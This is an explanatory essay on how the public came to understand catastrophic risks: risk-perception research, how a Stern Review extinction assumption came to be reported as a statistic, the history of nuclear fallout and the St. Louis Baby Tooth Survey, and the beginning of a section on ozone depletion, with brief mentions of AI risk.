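# How the public came to understand fallout, ozone loss, asteroids and pandemics, and what carries over to AI risk

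## What makes a danger to all humanity hard to judge

Since 1945 the public has had to judge several dangers that could in principle harm everyone on Earth. The first was fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter. In the 1970s chemists warned that industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out ultraviolet light. In the 1980s scientists predicted a nuclear winter, in which smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would chill the planet. Asteroid impact, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) came after. Hardly anyone could observe these dangers directly or check the calculations behind them, so people's beliefs depended heavily on what scientists told them, on the images and stories in the press, and on whom they trusted.

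A species-level hazard could kill or permanently harm a large part of humanity, up to extinction. Fallout from weapons tests, ozone loss and most pandemics threatened a great many people but not the survival of the species. Nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics and AI qualify as species-level hazards only in their worst forms. Public argument has often blurred this distinction. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) quotes the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs could "put an end to the human race". The warning was about war, but weapons tests were already releasing the kind of radioactive particles the signatories feared.

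The idea that humans could go extinct is fairly new. Beard and Bronson note that in older stories about the end of the world, humanity nearly always continues, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or in a new cosmic cycle. People could imagine a final end from natural causes only after they had found fossils of vanished species and recognized that humans differ little in kind from other animals.

### Why experience teaches so little

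People learn about most risks from past cases, but human extinction has none, and nobody could survive to record one. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* describes the events that could cause it as either historically very improbable or wholly unprecedented. Statisticians can estimate a probability from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Mandel (2023) argues in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that extinction through AI has no close reference class, so the arguments on both sides rely on loose analogies and the estimates vary greatly.

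Even where there is a record of past disasters, people hesitate to expect anything much worse than it shows. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites Robert Kates's finding that people on flood plains saw no need to prepare for losses greater than those from recent floods. Sales of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and fall as memories fade. Both patterns reflect the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine it. The shortcut can also make people overestimate a danger. When researchers in genetic engineering publicly raised the remote chance that newly made organisms might escape, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the researchers soon regretted having spoken.

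A danger is also harder to judge when it is invisible and its harm is delayed. Nobody can see radiation or ultraviolet light, and a cancer that appears twenty years later doesn't show what caused it. Each uneventful day looks like evidence of safety. Slovic and colleagues describe the same effect in bad drivers, who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without crashing and conclude that they are skilled.

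Experts' judgment also weakens once the data run out. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. In another experiment, students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with half the main branches removed. The share of failures they assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled, and professional mechanics did almost as badly. An expert who calculates a tiny probability of catastrophe may likewise have left out the way it would happen. The physicist John Holdren objected to nuclear reactor safety studies because the chance of a serious error in the analysis was so large that the tiny probability it produced meant little.

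### Dread and the unknown

Experts and the public disagree about risk partly because they mean different things by the word. The evidence comes from psychometric studies, which measure perceptions of risk by questionnaire. In one, *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic's group asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a civic club and risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. For the 25 items with usable figures on yearly deaths, the experts' ratings followed the death counts closely, while lay people's ratings did so only moderately.

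Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths roughly resemble the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death counts does not explain the difference. Lay people also consider other things when they judge risk. To find out which, the researchers had people rate the same 30 items on nine qualities, including whether exposure is voluntary, whether the harm is delayed and whether a mishap is likely to kill. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as controllable and well known too. The researchers therefore ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scales that can reproduce the correlations among many ratings, and found that two scales were enough.

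Hazards score high on the scale of dread risk when they feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and fatal. They score high on the scale of unknown risk when they seem new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, made these two scales a standard reference. Dread matters more. The higher a hazard scores on it, the more people want the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favor.

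Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on almost every quality. Nearly 40% expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Medical X-rays also expose people to radiation but did not cause the same dread.

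The two scales cannot fully explain public alarm, because they predict it for every species-level hazard, and the public was unconcerned about some of these for decades. The scales summarize group averages, and respondents can rate only the qualities that the researcher lists. Slovic and colleagues concede that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised the more basic objection that questionnaires about perception miss the social processes that lead people to fear some dangers and not others.

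### How concern spreads and fades

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to connect the psychology to those social processes. Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups raise or lower public concern about a hazard, whatever its measured size. In their model, borrowed from communications engineering, news of an event passes through "stations", including scientists, agencies, reporters, activists, opinion leaders and friends. Each station filters the message, interprets it and sends on a changed version. Heavy coverage, open dispute among experts, dramatic language and loaded symbols tend to increase concern. The public's response then has further effects, such as new rules, lost sales or distrust of a whole industry, and people react to those in turn.

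The public's response to an event depends heavily on what it appears to foretell, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck may kill many people and change little, because everyone thinks they understand trains. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably released too little radiation to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and fewer operating hours for reactors around the world. Their examples of potentially strong signals include the report that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were depleting the ozone layer, because it alerted people to a new and possibly catastrophic risk. People can also worry much less than the measured danger warrants, as with smoking or with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Because the scheme allows for both strong and weak reactions, it fits almost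 any history after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a framework and left open whether it could ever predict a particular controversy.

Facts usually pass through the stations in a frame, a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. The same ozone measurements can support a story about careless consumers, negligent manufacturers, or jobs at risk from unproven science. Ungar's bridging metaphors, familiar images that help people understand a strange mechanism, often convey the frame. Small changes in wording also affect how people judge a risk. *Facts vs. Fears* describes an experiment in which people who estimated the death rate of influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and were asked to estimate the total number of deaths.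 They gave 4,800, or 6 per 100,000 cases.

People also avoid judging a danger themselves by following an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what position to take. This is reasonable when the matter is technical and the figure is well informed. It leads to polarization, a widening gap between political camps, when leaders on opposite sides send opposite cues. Kasperson and colleagues expected polarization over any risk that enters a political campaign. Group loyalties then shape how people interpret later news, and may persist even when evidence contradicts their group's position.

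Public attention to a danger also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs, with the American environmental movement in mind, described an "issue-attention cycle." At first the problem exists, often at its worst, but only specialists care. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people realize what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They grow discouraged or bored and lose interest. The issue then gets little attention for a long time, though the agencies and programs founded during the alarm carry on. On this account, a drop in public attention is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk.

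### What a poll measures

Discussions of "public concern" conflate four things. The simplest is awareness, which means having heard of the hazard. Understanding the mechanism requires more, since someone may know the phrase "nuclear winter" without knowing that soot causes the cooling. Stated concern is the worry people report to interviewers. Salience is the weight they give the issue when they vote, spend money or otherwise act.

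People can rate a risk as serious and still do little about it. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman points out in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that people asked to rank the risks in their lives correctly place car crashes near the top, yet many drive carelessly. In a survey of 183 Americans reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% called human extinction bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents averaged 6.0 on how strongly it needs preventing. They also rated work to reduce the risk as more important to fund than areas such as education and health care, averaging 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. Actual spending on such work is comparatively small. Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, so polls about AI call for the same caution.

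Schubert and colleagues also tested what people find bad about extinction, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second gap was much greater, because only extinction would eliminate humanity's whole future. Of the 213 British participants who reached this question in the basic version, 23% chose the second gap.

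Other participants saw altered versions, and the researchers repeated the experiment in the United States. Each figure is the share of participants who judged the second gap greater.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
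| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, far better future | 77% | 67% |

Every change raised the share of people who chose the second gap, although the American result for sterilization fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims and hardly consider the lost future unless someone mentions it. Among people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction, 24 of 28 chose the second gap without prompting.

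The majority's answer is defensible. Four times as many people die in the first gap as in the second, so anyone who counts deaths will choose it, and philosophers still disagree about whether lives that never begin should count as a loss. In practice, the step from "most people would die" to "everyone would die" matters less to most listeners than to the people giving the warning.

### How an assumption became a statistic

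In spring 2016 several news outlets told readers they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, put an American's risk of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The figure for human extinction, a 0.1% chance each year, came from the *Stern Review*, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of climate change for the British government.

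The arithmetic is correct. The yearly chance of dying in a crash, one in 9,395, is about 0.0106%, so a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction is 9.4 times as large. Over 78 years, roughly the lifetime that Geier's two figures imply, the chance of dying in an extinction would be 7.5% (1 − 0.999^78), compared with 0.8% for a crash.

The trouble is that the crash rate comes from a count of tens of thousands of deaths a year, while Stern chose the 0.1% annual chance of extinction. He used it to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. He thought their welfare should not count for less merely because it lies in the future, so he discounted it only for the chance that those generations might never exist. At 0.1% a year, welfare a century ahead counts for about 90% as much as welfare today.

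In a model of this kind, the result depends heavily on the assumed annual risk of extinction. If the assumption is changed from 0.1% to 0.01%, extinction becomes slightly less likely than a fatal crash, while at 1% it becomes 94 times likelier than one. No body of evidence on extinction supported the choice among these values. The 0.1% assumption also implies that humanity has about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years, which hardly anyone would offer as a forecast.

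Sandman traces how the number's meaning changed. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that the *Stern Review* had "suggested" a 0.1% chance. A large pull-quote in their report included the words "If this estimate is correct" and made the comparison with car crashes. Robinson Meyer built an article in *The Atlantic* around it. In *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post on the forum Slashdot, the user HughPickens.com presented the figure as an estimate of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war, and extended it to 9.5% a century. Stern had never tied the number to those specific causes. Each step fits Kasperson and colleagues' account of stations that receive a message, alter it and send it on.

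A critic on Tumblr spotted the error. A correction to the report was published, and *The Atlantic* agreed to add its own, which misprinted the figure as .01. Sandman recalls a similar case from 2004. An economist at the US Centers for Disease Control ran a set of assumptions about a flu pandemic through a computer model, and the press reported the output, 2 to 7.4 million deaths, as the agency's prediction.

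Withdrawing the 0.1% left the probability of extinction unknown rather than lower, and an unknown probability is harder to report and to think about. Sandman observes that people struggle to think of a danger as both "awful" and "unlikely", so they focus on one and dismiss the other. They tend to overreact if the danger upsets them, unless the fear becomes unbearable and turns into denial, and they stop thinking about it if they see nothing they could do. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and their Torino Scale combines the chance of an impact with its energy in a single public number, but nobody can do the same calculation for a nuclear war or advanced AI.

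## Radioactive fallout, from Castle Bravo to the 1963 test ban

Almost everyone knew about the atomic bomb soon after the Second World War. By August 1946, as Eberhart (2020) recounts in a republished report on surveys from that summer, only about 2% of Americans had not heard of it. Far fewer knew about the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion leaves behind, because most of the research on it was secret. During the war, government scientists had given animals the radioactive products of splitting uranium and found that one of them, strontium-90, caused leukemia and bone cancer. In 1945 researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory speculated that 10,000 megatons of explosions in the open air might produce enough fallout to threaten human life on the planet. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

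In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons, began Project Sunshine, a secret worldwide survey of strontium-90. Its researchers gathered plants, soil and the bones of dead infants from several continents, mostly without the parents' knowledge or consent (de Chadarevian, 2024, *Collecting data on a global scale*). Meanwhile, the AEC was telling the public that fallout was harmless.

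### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was about 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and far more than the designers had predicted. The fireball touched the ground and sucked up pulverized coral, which fell back as radioactive ash. The high-altitude winds had shifted, so the ash missed the rafts set out to measure it. It came down on 236 Marshall Islanders, some thirty Americans at a weather station, and a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles from the explosion. All 23 of the boat's crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

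The Japanese press covered the crew's illness intensively, and the story spread worldwide. On March 31 Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, described fallout at a White House news conference. Two days later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. From then on, the debate about fallout included whether to ban the tests.

Bravo was a warning event, a limited harm that people took as evidence of a larger danger. Its signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' sense, was high because the victims were fishermen at work, far from any battlefield, and because their catch was food. The AEC took almost a year to publish an account of the test, *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, in which Strauss (1955) still had to explain that "fallout" was the word "now applied" to the phenomenon. Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles, roughly the land area of New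 Jersey, so heavily that survival there might have depended on shelter or prompt evacuation. Up to 140 miles downwind, the radioactivity would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone who took no precautions.

Strauss presented these facts as a guide to surviving a war. The basement of an ordinary house would cut the radiation to a tenth, and a cellar under three feet of earth would cut it to about 1/5000. The report was reassuring about the tests themselves, putting the average American's exposure from all the nuclear explosions so far at about the same as one chest X-ray. Readers thus learned from the same report that fallout could kill across thousands of square miles and that the fallout already reaching them was no cause for serious concern.

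### From the explosion to a child's teeth

Smaller bombs dropped most of their debris fairly close to the test site. Hydrogen bombs threw theirs into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it spread around the globe and sank back over several years before rain and snow carried it to the ground. The first maps of strontium-90 showed bands circling the Earth, with the highest levels in the northern hemisphere, far from the Pacific test sites.

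Splitting uranium produces more than two hundred radioactive isotopes. Strontium-90 worried researchers most because living things handle strontium much as they handle calcium, the element directly above it in the periodic table. The Committee for Nuclear Information wrote in its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey*, from about 1960, "Wherever calcium goes, strontium-90 goes as well." Grass takes both elements from the soil, cows eat the grass, and both pass into milk. Children drink the milk and build the strontium into their growing bones and teeth. The committee estimated that about half the strontium-90 in people's diets came from milk.

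Bone renews itself slowly, so the strontium stays there for years, and half of it is still radioactive after about 29 years. Its radiation can reach the marrow, where the body makes blood cells. Iodine-131 and cesium-137, also produced by the explosions, seemed less threatening at the time because iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, and the body soon excretes cesium-137.

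A child's body does favor calcium over strontium to some extent. Harold Rosenthal, the biochemist who later measured thousands of St. Louis children's teeth, worked out how much strontium gets through. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, treated a tooth as a mixture of calcium laid down before birth and calcium laid down after it. In a front baby tooth the shares are 32% and 68%. For every gram of calcium, a pregnant woman's whole diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 as milk did, but only 18% of that concentration reached the bones of the fetus. A bottle-fed baby lived on milk alone and screened out very little, so Rosenthal set the figure after birth at 80%. The concentration in the tooth, as a fraction of that in milk, is then:

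0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64

The value measured from the teeth was 0.63. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rosenthal had chosen the 80% as a reasonable middle value. But the measurements fell close to a straight line, both while fallout was rising and while it was declining, so anyone who knew how much strontium-90 was in the milk could estimate how much was in the children.

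### A tiny risk multiplied by everyone

The AEC mainly argued that fallout added little to the radiation people already received. Everyone receives natural background radiation from rocks, space and their own bodies. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated this at about 4.3 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) over 30 years. If testing continued at the recent rate, fallout would add about 0.1 roentgen over the same period, an increase of a little over 2%. Medical X-rays added far more. The AEC also argued that the country needed the tests for its defense, and that without them it would not have known how dangerous fallout could be in a war.

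The best-known critic was Linus Pauling, a chemist who had won the Nobel Prize in 1954. Pauling accepted that the risk to any one person was tiny and multiplied it by the number of people exposed. Figures available by 1957 are enough to do this for leukemia. The geneticist Edward Lewis had studied survivors of the atomic bombings and patients treated with X-rays, and estimated that each roentgen or so of exposure caused about two extra cases a year per million people. For someone who has received 0.1 roentgen, the added risk is:

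0.1 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 5 million per year

If all of the roughly 2.8 billion people then alive had received that dose, it would have caused 560 additional cases of leukemia every year. The Academy warned that its estimate of the dose could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range from about 110 cases to 2,800. The calculation overestimates leukemia cases because it applies an American dose to the whole world, and less fallout reached the southern hemisphere. It also omits other cancers and genetic damage, which would add to the total harm.

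Both sides could accept the numbers in this calculation and still disagree about the answer, because the multiplication works only if risk stays proportional to dose all the way down to zero. This is called the no-threshold assumption. If the body can repair all the damage from doses below some threshold, each person's added risk is zero, and so is the total. Lewis's evidence came largely from people who had received much larger doses. Nobody could check the assumption by counting cases, because leukemia already killed dozens of people per million every year and an extra fifth of a case per million would not have been detectable in any health statistics.

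Officials relied on a safety threshold when they discussed fallout in milk. In 1958 the US Public Health Service reported that St. Louis had the most strontium-90 in its milk of the five cities it had tested, but that a lifetime of drinking that milk would bring a person to only about a quarter of the safe limit. Many physicists replied that there was little evidence for any safe limit, according to *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* in The Appendix. Radiation protection is now usually based on the no-threshold model. The United Nations committee on radiation, founded in 1955, adopted a form of Pauling's multiplication when it introduced the "collective dose," which adds up small exposures across a population.

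The death toll from fallout is still uncertain. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) cites a federal estimate that worldwide fallout caused 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000. It also cites the economist Keith Meyers, who attributed between 395,000 and 695,000 excess American deaths to the Nevada tests.

Newspaper readers met the same contradiction in the headlines. Around 1959, the Boston public broadcaster WGBH aired a discussion of press coverage of fallout. The moderator described how two Pittsburgh papers had run the same science writer's story on an AEC report under different headlines. One paper called the toll from the tests small and the other said radioactive carbon would kill 172 children a year, though both headlines could have been accurate.

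The guests on the program disagreed about the decision to test as well as the arithmetic. Earl Ubell, science editor of the *New York Herald Tribune*, observed that the country accepted about a hundred accidental deaths a year as a consequence of having an army, and suggested that its leaders had made the same kind of decision about testing. The physicist Stanley Livingston answered that fallout also landed on people in other countries, who had no part in that decision. Livingston thought the press had missed what the dispute was really about. Scientists on both sides agreed on the basic facts, so more measurements could not settle their disagreement. Those in government wanted to keep developing weapons, while many outside government hoped that a test ban would lead to larger agreements.

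### The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

Strontium-90 became a political issue in the 1956 presidential campaign, when the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) quotes his claim that a single tablespoon of strontium-90, shared among all humanity, would put a dangerous level of radioactivity in everyone's bones. Stevenson lost the election. In 1957 Pauling spoke at Washington University in St. Louis and then drafted a petition against testing with two of its professors, the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner. By January 1958 it had the signatures of 9,235 scientists.

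That spring Condon, Commoner and other scientists joined with local citizens to found the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, 93 of its 185 charter members were women, and the membership included doctors, ministers and rabbis. Many members opposed testing, but after some debate they decided the committee would take no position on it. Its job was to supply facts, through a newsletter and public talks, so that people could make up their own minds.

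In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies around the world collect children's baby teeth. Researchers had been measuring strontium-90 in bones from autopsies, but these were scarce. Teeth were plentiful, and they preserve a better record because the crown hardly changes once it has formed. A tooth lost at age seven shows how much strontium-90 was in the child's diet, and the mother's, around the time of birth. The St. Louis committee took up the idea that December. It had to hurry because the teeth children were then losing had formed before the large hydrogen bomb tests, and once those teeth were gone, nobody could establish the earlier level of strontium-90.

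Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey, and volunteers, most of them women, collected the teeth. They handed out forms through schools, libraries, dentists and drugstores, and publicized the survey on children's television. Parents filled in the child's date of birth, where the mother lived while pregnant, where the child lived for the first year, and whether the child was breastfed or bottle-fed. In return the child got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science." Some children addressed their letters to "Tooth Fairy, St. Louis," and the post office delivered them. In one month in 1960 the survey received 10,000 teeth.

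Volunteers numbered each tooth and its card, and dentists sorted the teeth by type and condition. A single tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure accurately, so the researchers pooled teeth of the same type from children born at about the same time and fed in the same way, ground them to powder, and measured the radioactivity per gram of calcium. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey did the first tests. From 1961 Rosenthal's group did the testing at Washington University's dental school, with a grant of $197,454 from the Public Health Service. They shielded their detector with steel from a First World War battleship, because metal made before 1945 contains no fallout.

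Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, under the title *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, from the 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. The main finding was about method: teeth take up strontium-90 in the same proportion as bone does, so they could replace autopsy samples. The paper also reported an increase. Front teeth of bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium, and those of children born in late 1954 contained 0.588. (In a picocurie of material, about two atoms decay each minute.)

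Later accounts give very different figures for the increase, mainly because they compare different years.

| Increase | Children compared, by date of birth | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | late 1951 and late 1954 | 1961 |
| Sevenfold | 1951 and 1957 | 1963 |
| 20- to 80-fold | 1950 and 1963 | 1969 |
| Fiftyfold | 1950 and 1963 or 1964 | in later summaries |
| Hundredfold | 1945 and 1965 | in later summaries |

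Alvarez and Mangano trace the first three to journal articles by Reiss and Rosenthal. Mangano's article gives the fiftyfold figure for 1963 births, and Medical Xpress (2009) gives it for 1964 births. The hundredfold figure comes from Washington University in St. Louis' own history, *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. These ratios are unstable because the level before the tests was close to zero, so a small change in that starting figure changes the ratio greatly. The measured amounts are more informative. In Rosenthal's measurements, front teeth reached 2.79 picocuries per gram for children born in 1957 and averaged 10.6 at the peak in late 1963 and early 1964. That peak is about 56 times the level Reiss found for late 1951.

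The totals differ for similar reasons. The survey catalogued almost 15,000 teeth in its first year. The Appendix puts the final number at more than 250,000, the university at almost 300,000, and Alvarez and Mangano at 320,000. The university is wrong to say that all the teeth were analyzed, because in 2001 its staff came across boxes holding tens of thousands of untested teeth, and a later inventory counted nearly 100,000. If 320,000 is the correct total, the laboratory used about 220,000.

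The survey measured exposure and could not show whether the strontium had made anyone ill. Yvonne Logan, who took over its operations in the early 1960s, said the group had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but could not test single teeth accurately enough. Decades later, Mangano's research group compared front teeth from 20 men who had died of cancer by age 50 with 40 from healthy men. The teeth from the men who had died contained more than twice as much strontium-90. Mangano does not consider the question settled, because there were so few cases.

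### What the public understood and what it wanted

Five years after Bravo, most Americans could not have followed the dispute over thresholds. On the WGBH program, Ubell cited two surveys by the National Association of Science Writers and the AEC. They found that at least a third of the public had never heard of fallout from an atomic bomb, and only about 12% understood it even at the simplest level. One reason was that few reporters could explain it. By Ubell's count, the country's roughly 2,000 daily newspapers employed sixty or seventy science writers in total.

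The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their nuclear tests in late 1958. A year later, 77% of Americans wanted the suspension to continue, according to the political scientist Eugene Rosi's 1965 review of the polls, cited in Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984). If the surveys are comparable, at least 65% of the public favored the suspension without understanding fallout. Boyer also reports that opposition to testing weakened whenever tension with Moscow rose and grew again when it eased. Many people, then, were judging how far they could trust the Soviet Union as well as how dangerous the fallout was.

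Most people who worried about fallout had learned of it through images and familiar figures. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, ran an advertisement showing the country's most trusted baby doctor frowning at a little girl, over the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." The *Saturday Evening Post* called fallout "the silent killer." In the film *Them!*, giant ants crawl out of a test site in New Mexico. In *On the Beach*, fallout from a nuclear war kills the last people on Earth. The Eisenhower cabinet discussed that film because the civil defense director feared it would leave audiences too hopeless to prepare. Fallout had nearly every quality of a dread risk, and people were exposed to it at home through milk.

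### Did the teeth persuade Kennedy?

In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. According to The Appendix, the tooth survey "ultimately persuaded" President John F. Kennedy to sign. John Gilster, one of the dentists who ran the laboratory study, told Medical Xpress that "we were given credit for stopping nuclear testing."

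Kennedy knew about the survey and cared about fallout. The committee sent its results to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who discussed them with Kennedy. The UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* (2021) reports that Reiss's son remembers answering the telephone in the spring of 1962 and hearing Kennedy ask for his mother. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). His position was close to Pauling's. He granted that the number of these children might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards, but he refused to treat the matter as one of statistics.

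The dates suggest that the tooth survey had less influence. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it helped lead Eisenhower to suspend testing, but the suspension began before the volunteers had collected any teeth. The same source says that the survey announced a thirtyfold increase in strontium-90 shortly before the treaty. Shed teeth could hardly have shown that in 1963, when most children born after 1957 still had their baby teeth. The fiftyfold increase that later accounts often mention came from the teeth of children who were infants when Kennedy signed the treaty. By then the teeth had shown a threefold rise, and a sevenfold one in an article published that year. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the findings to the Senate in August, after the negotiations had ended, so his testimony could influence only the vote on ratification.

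Kennedy had plenty of other evidence about fallout. The government was measuring strontium-90 in milk, and the monthly level in St. Louis peaked in June 1963. In 1962 the United Nations committee called for a final end to testing. Its first report, in 1958, drew more than half its material from American and British data, but the second gave more weight to countries such as India and Sweden, which received fallout without testing any weapons.

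Fallout was only one of four reasons that Kennedy gave for the treaty. The others were to ease tension with the Soviet Union, to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons and to slow the arms race. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. The Soviet leadership also had to agree, and nobody has suggested that the study of teeth from Missouri influenced its decision. Talks on a complete ban had stalled for years over how to inspect for underground tests. A treaty that exempted those tests avoided the dispute and still stopped most of the fallout, so we can't tell from its terms whether reaching an agreement or reducing fallout mattered more.

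The evidence that the survey had an influence is stronger for the Senate. Commoner recalled a flood of letters from parents, and said that senators were impressed because the writers "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. Commoner was a leading campaigner and so not a neutral witness, but his account is compatible with the polls, since a well-informed minority can write many letters while most of the public remains vague about the subject. De Chadarevian concludes that the survey did more than the United Nations reports to win over American opinion, because it showed the effect of distant explosions on the children of one ordinary city. The evidence supports calling the survey one influence on public opinion and on the Senate's vote, but it does not show that Kennedy would have refused the treaty without it.

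### Why concern fell after 1963

The Senate approved the treaty on September 24, 1963, and public interest in nuclear weapons soon collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, dissolved in 1964 after only 25 delegates came to a convention.

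This looks like the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, except that people lost interest after an apparent success, whereas Downs expected the cost of solving the problem to discourage them. Part of the relief was justified. The strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from about 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. Relations with Moscow had also improved, and Boyer grants that the decline in fear of war had "a certain rational basis."

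Boyer gives several further reasons. Treaties gave an impression of steady progress. The government promoted nuclear power as clean and modern, which competed with the frightening image of the atom. Nuclear strategy became a specialty for experts, whose vocabulary shut other people out. Most important for the comparison with later dangers, the weapons came to seem less immediate, because underground tests produced neither the mushroom clouds that people had seen on film nor the radioactive substance that might be in anyone's milk. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton proposed instead that people had numbed themselves to a threat too terrible to think about. Boyer objects that numbing should have been just as strong in the 1950s, when millions of people were alarmed.

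The treaty ended the exposure but left the weapons in place. Boyer notes that the United States tested more often over the next five years than it had over the previous five, and that some of the explosions were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Both superpowers built larger arsenals. The arms control specialist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster." Parents had won their campaign against strontium-90 in their children's bones, but the danger of nuclear war had no comparable measurement that families could follow from month to month.

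## Ozone depletion, from the spray can to the Montreal Protocol

Parents in the 1950s had no way to keep strontium-90 out of the milk supply, but millions of Americans who worried about the ozone layer in the 1970s could act on it by switching deodorants, and did. They switched before anyone had measured ozone loss from the gases in spray cans, and about a decade before the phrase "ozone hole" appeared. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which eventually ended nearly all production of those gases. People often credit this success to the image of a hole in a shield, which may help explain the treaty but came too late to explain the change in what people bought.

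### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule made of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the lower stratosphere, roughly 12 to 19 miles up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and can cause cancer. If all the ozone overhead were brought down to ground level, it would normally form a layer only about three millimeters thick. Scientists measure this thickness in Dobson units, with 100 units to the millimeter, so a normal reading is about 300.

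Sunlight constantly makes ozone. Its ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each can join another oxygen molecule to form ozone. Other reactions turn ozone back into ordinary oxygen. The ozone layer keeps its thickness as long as the two processes balance.

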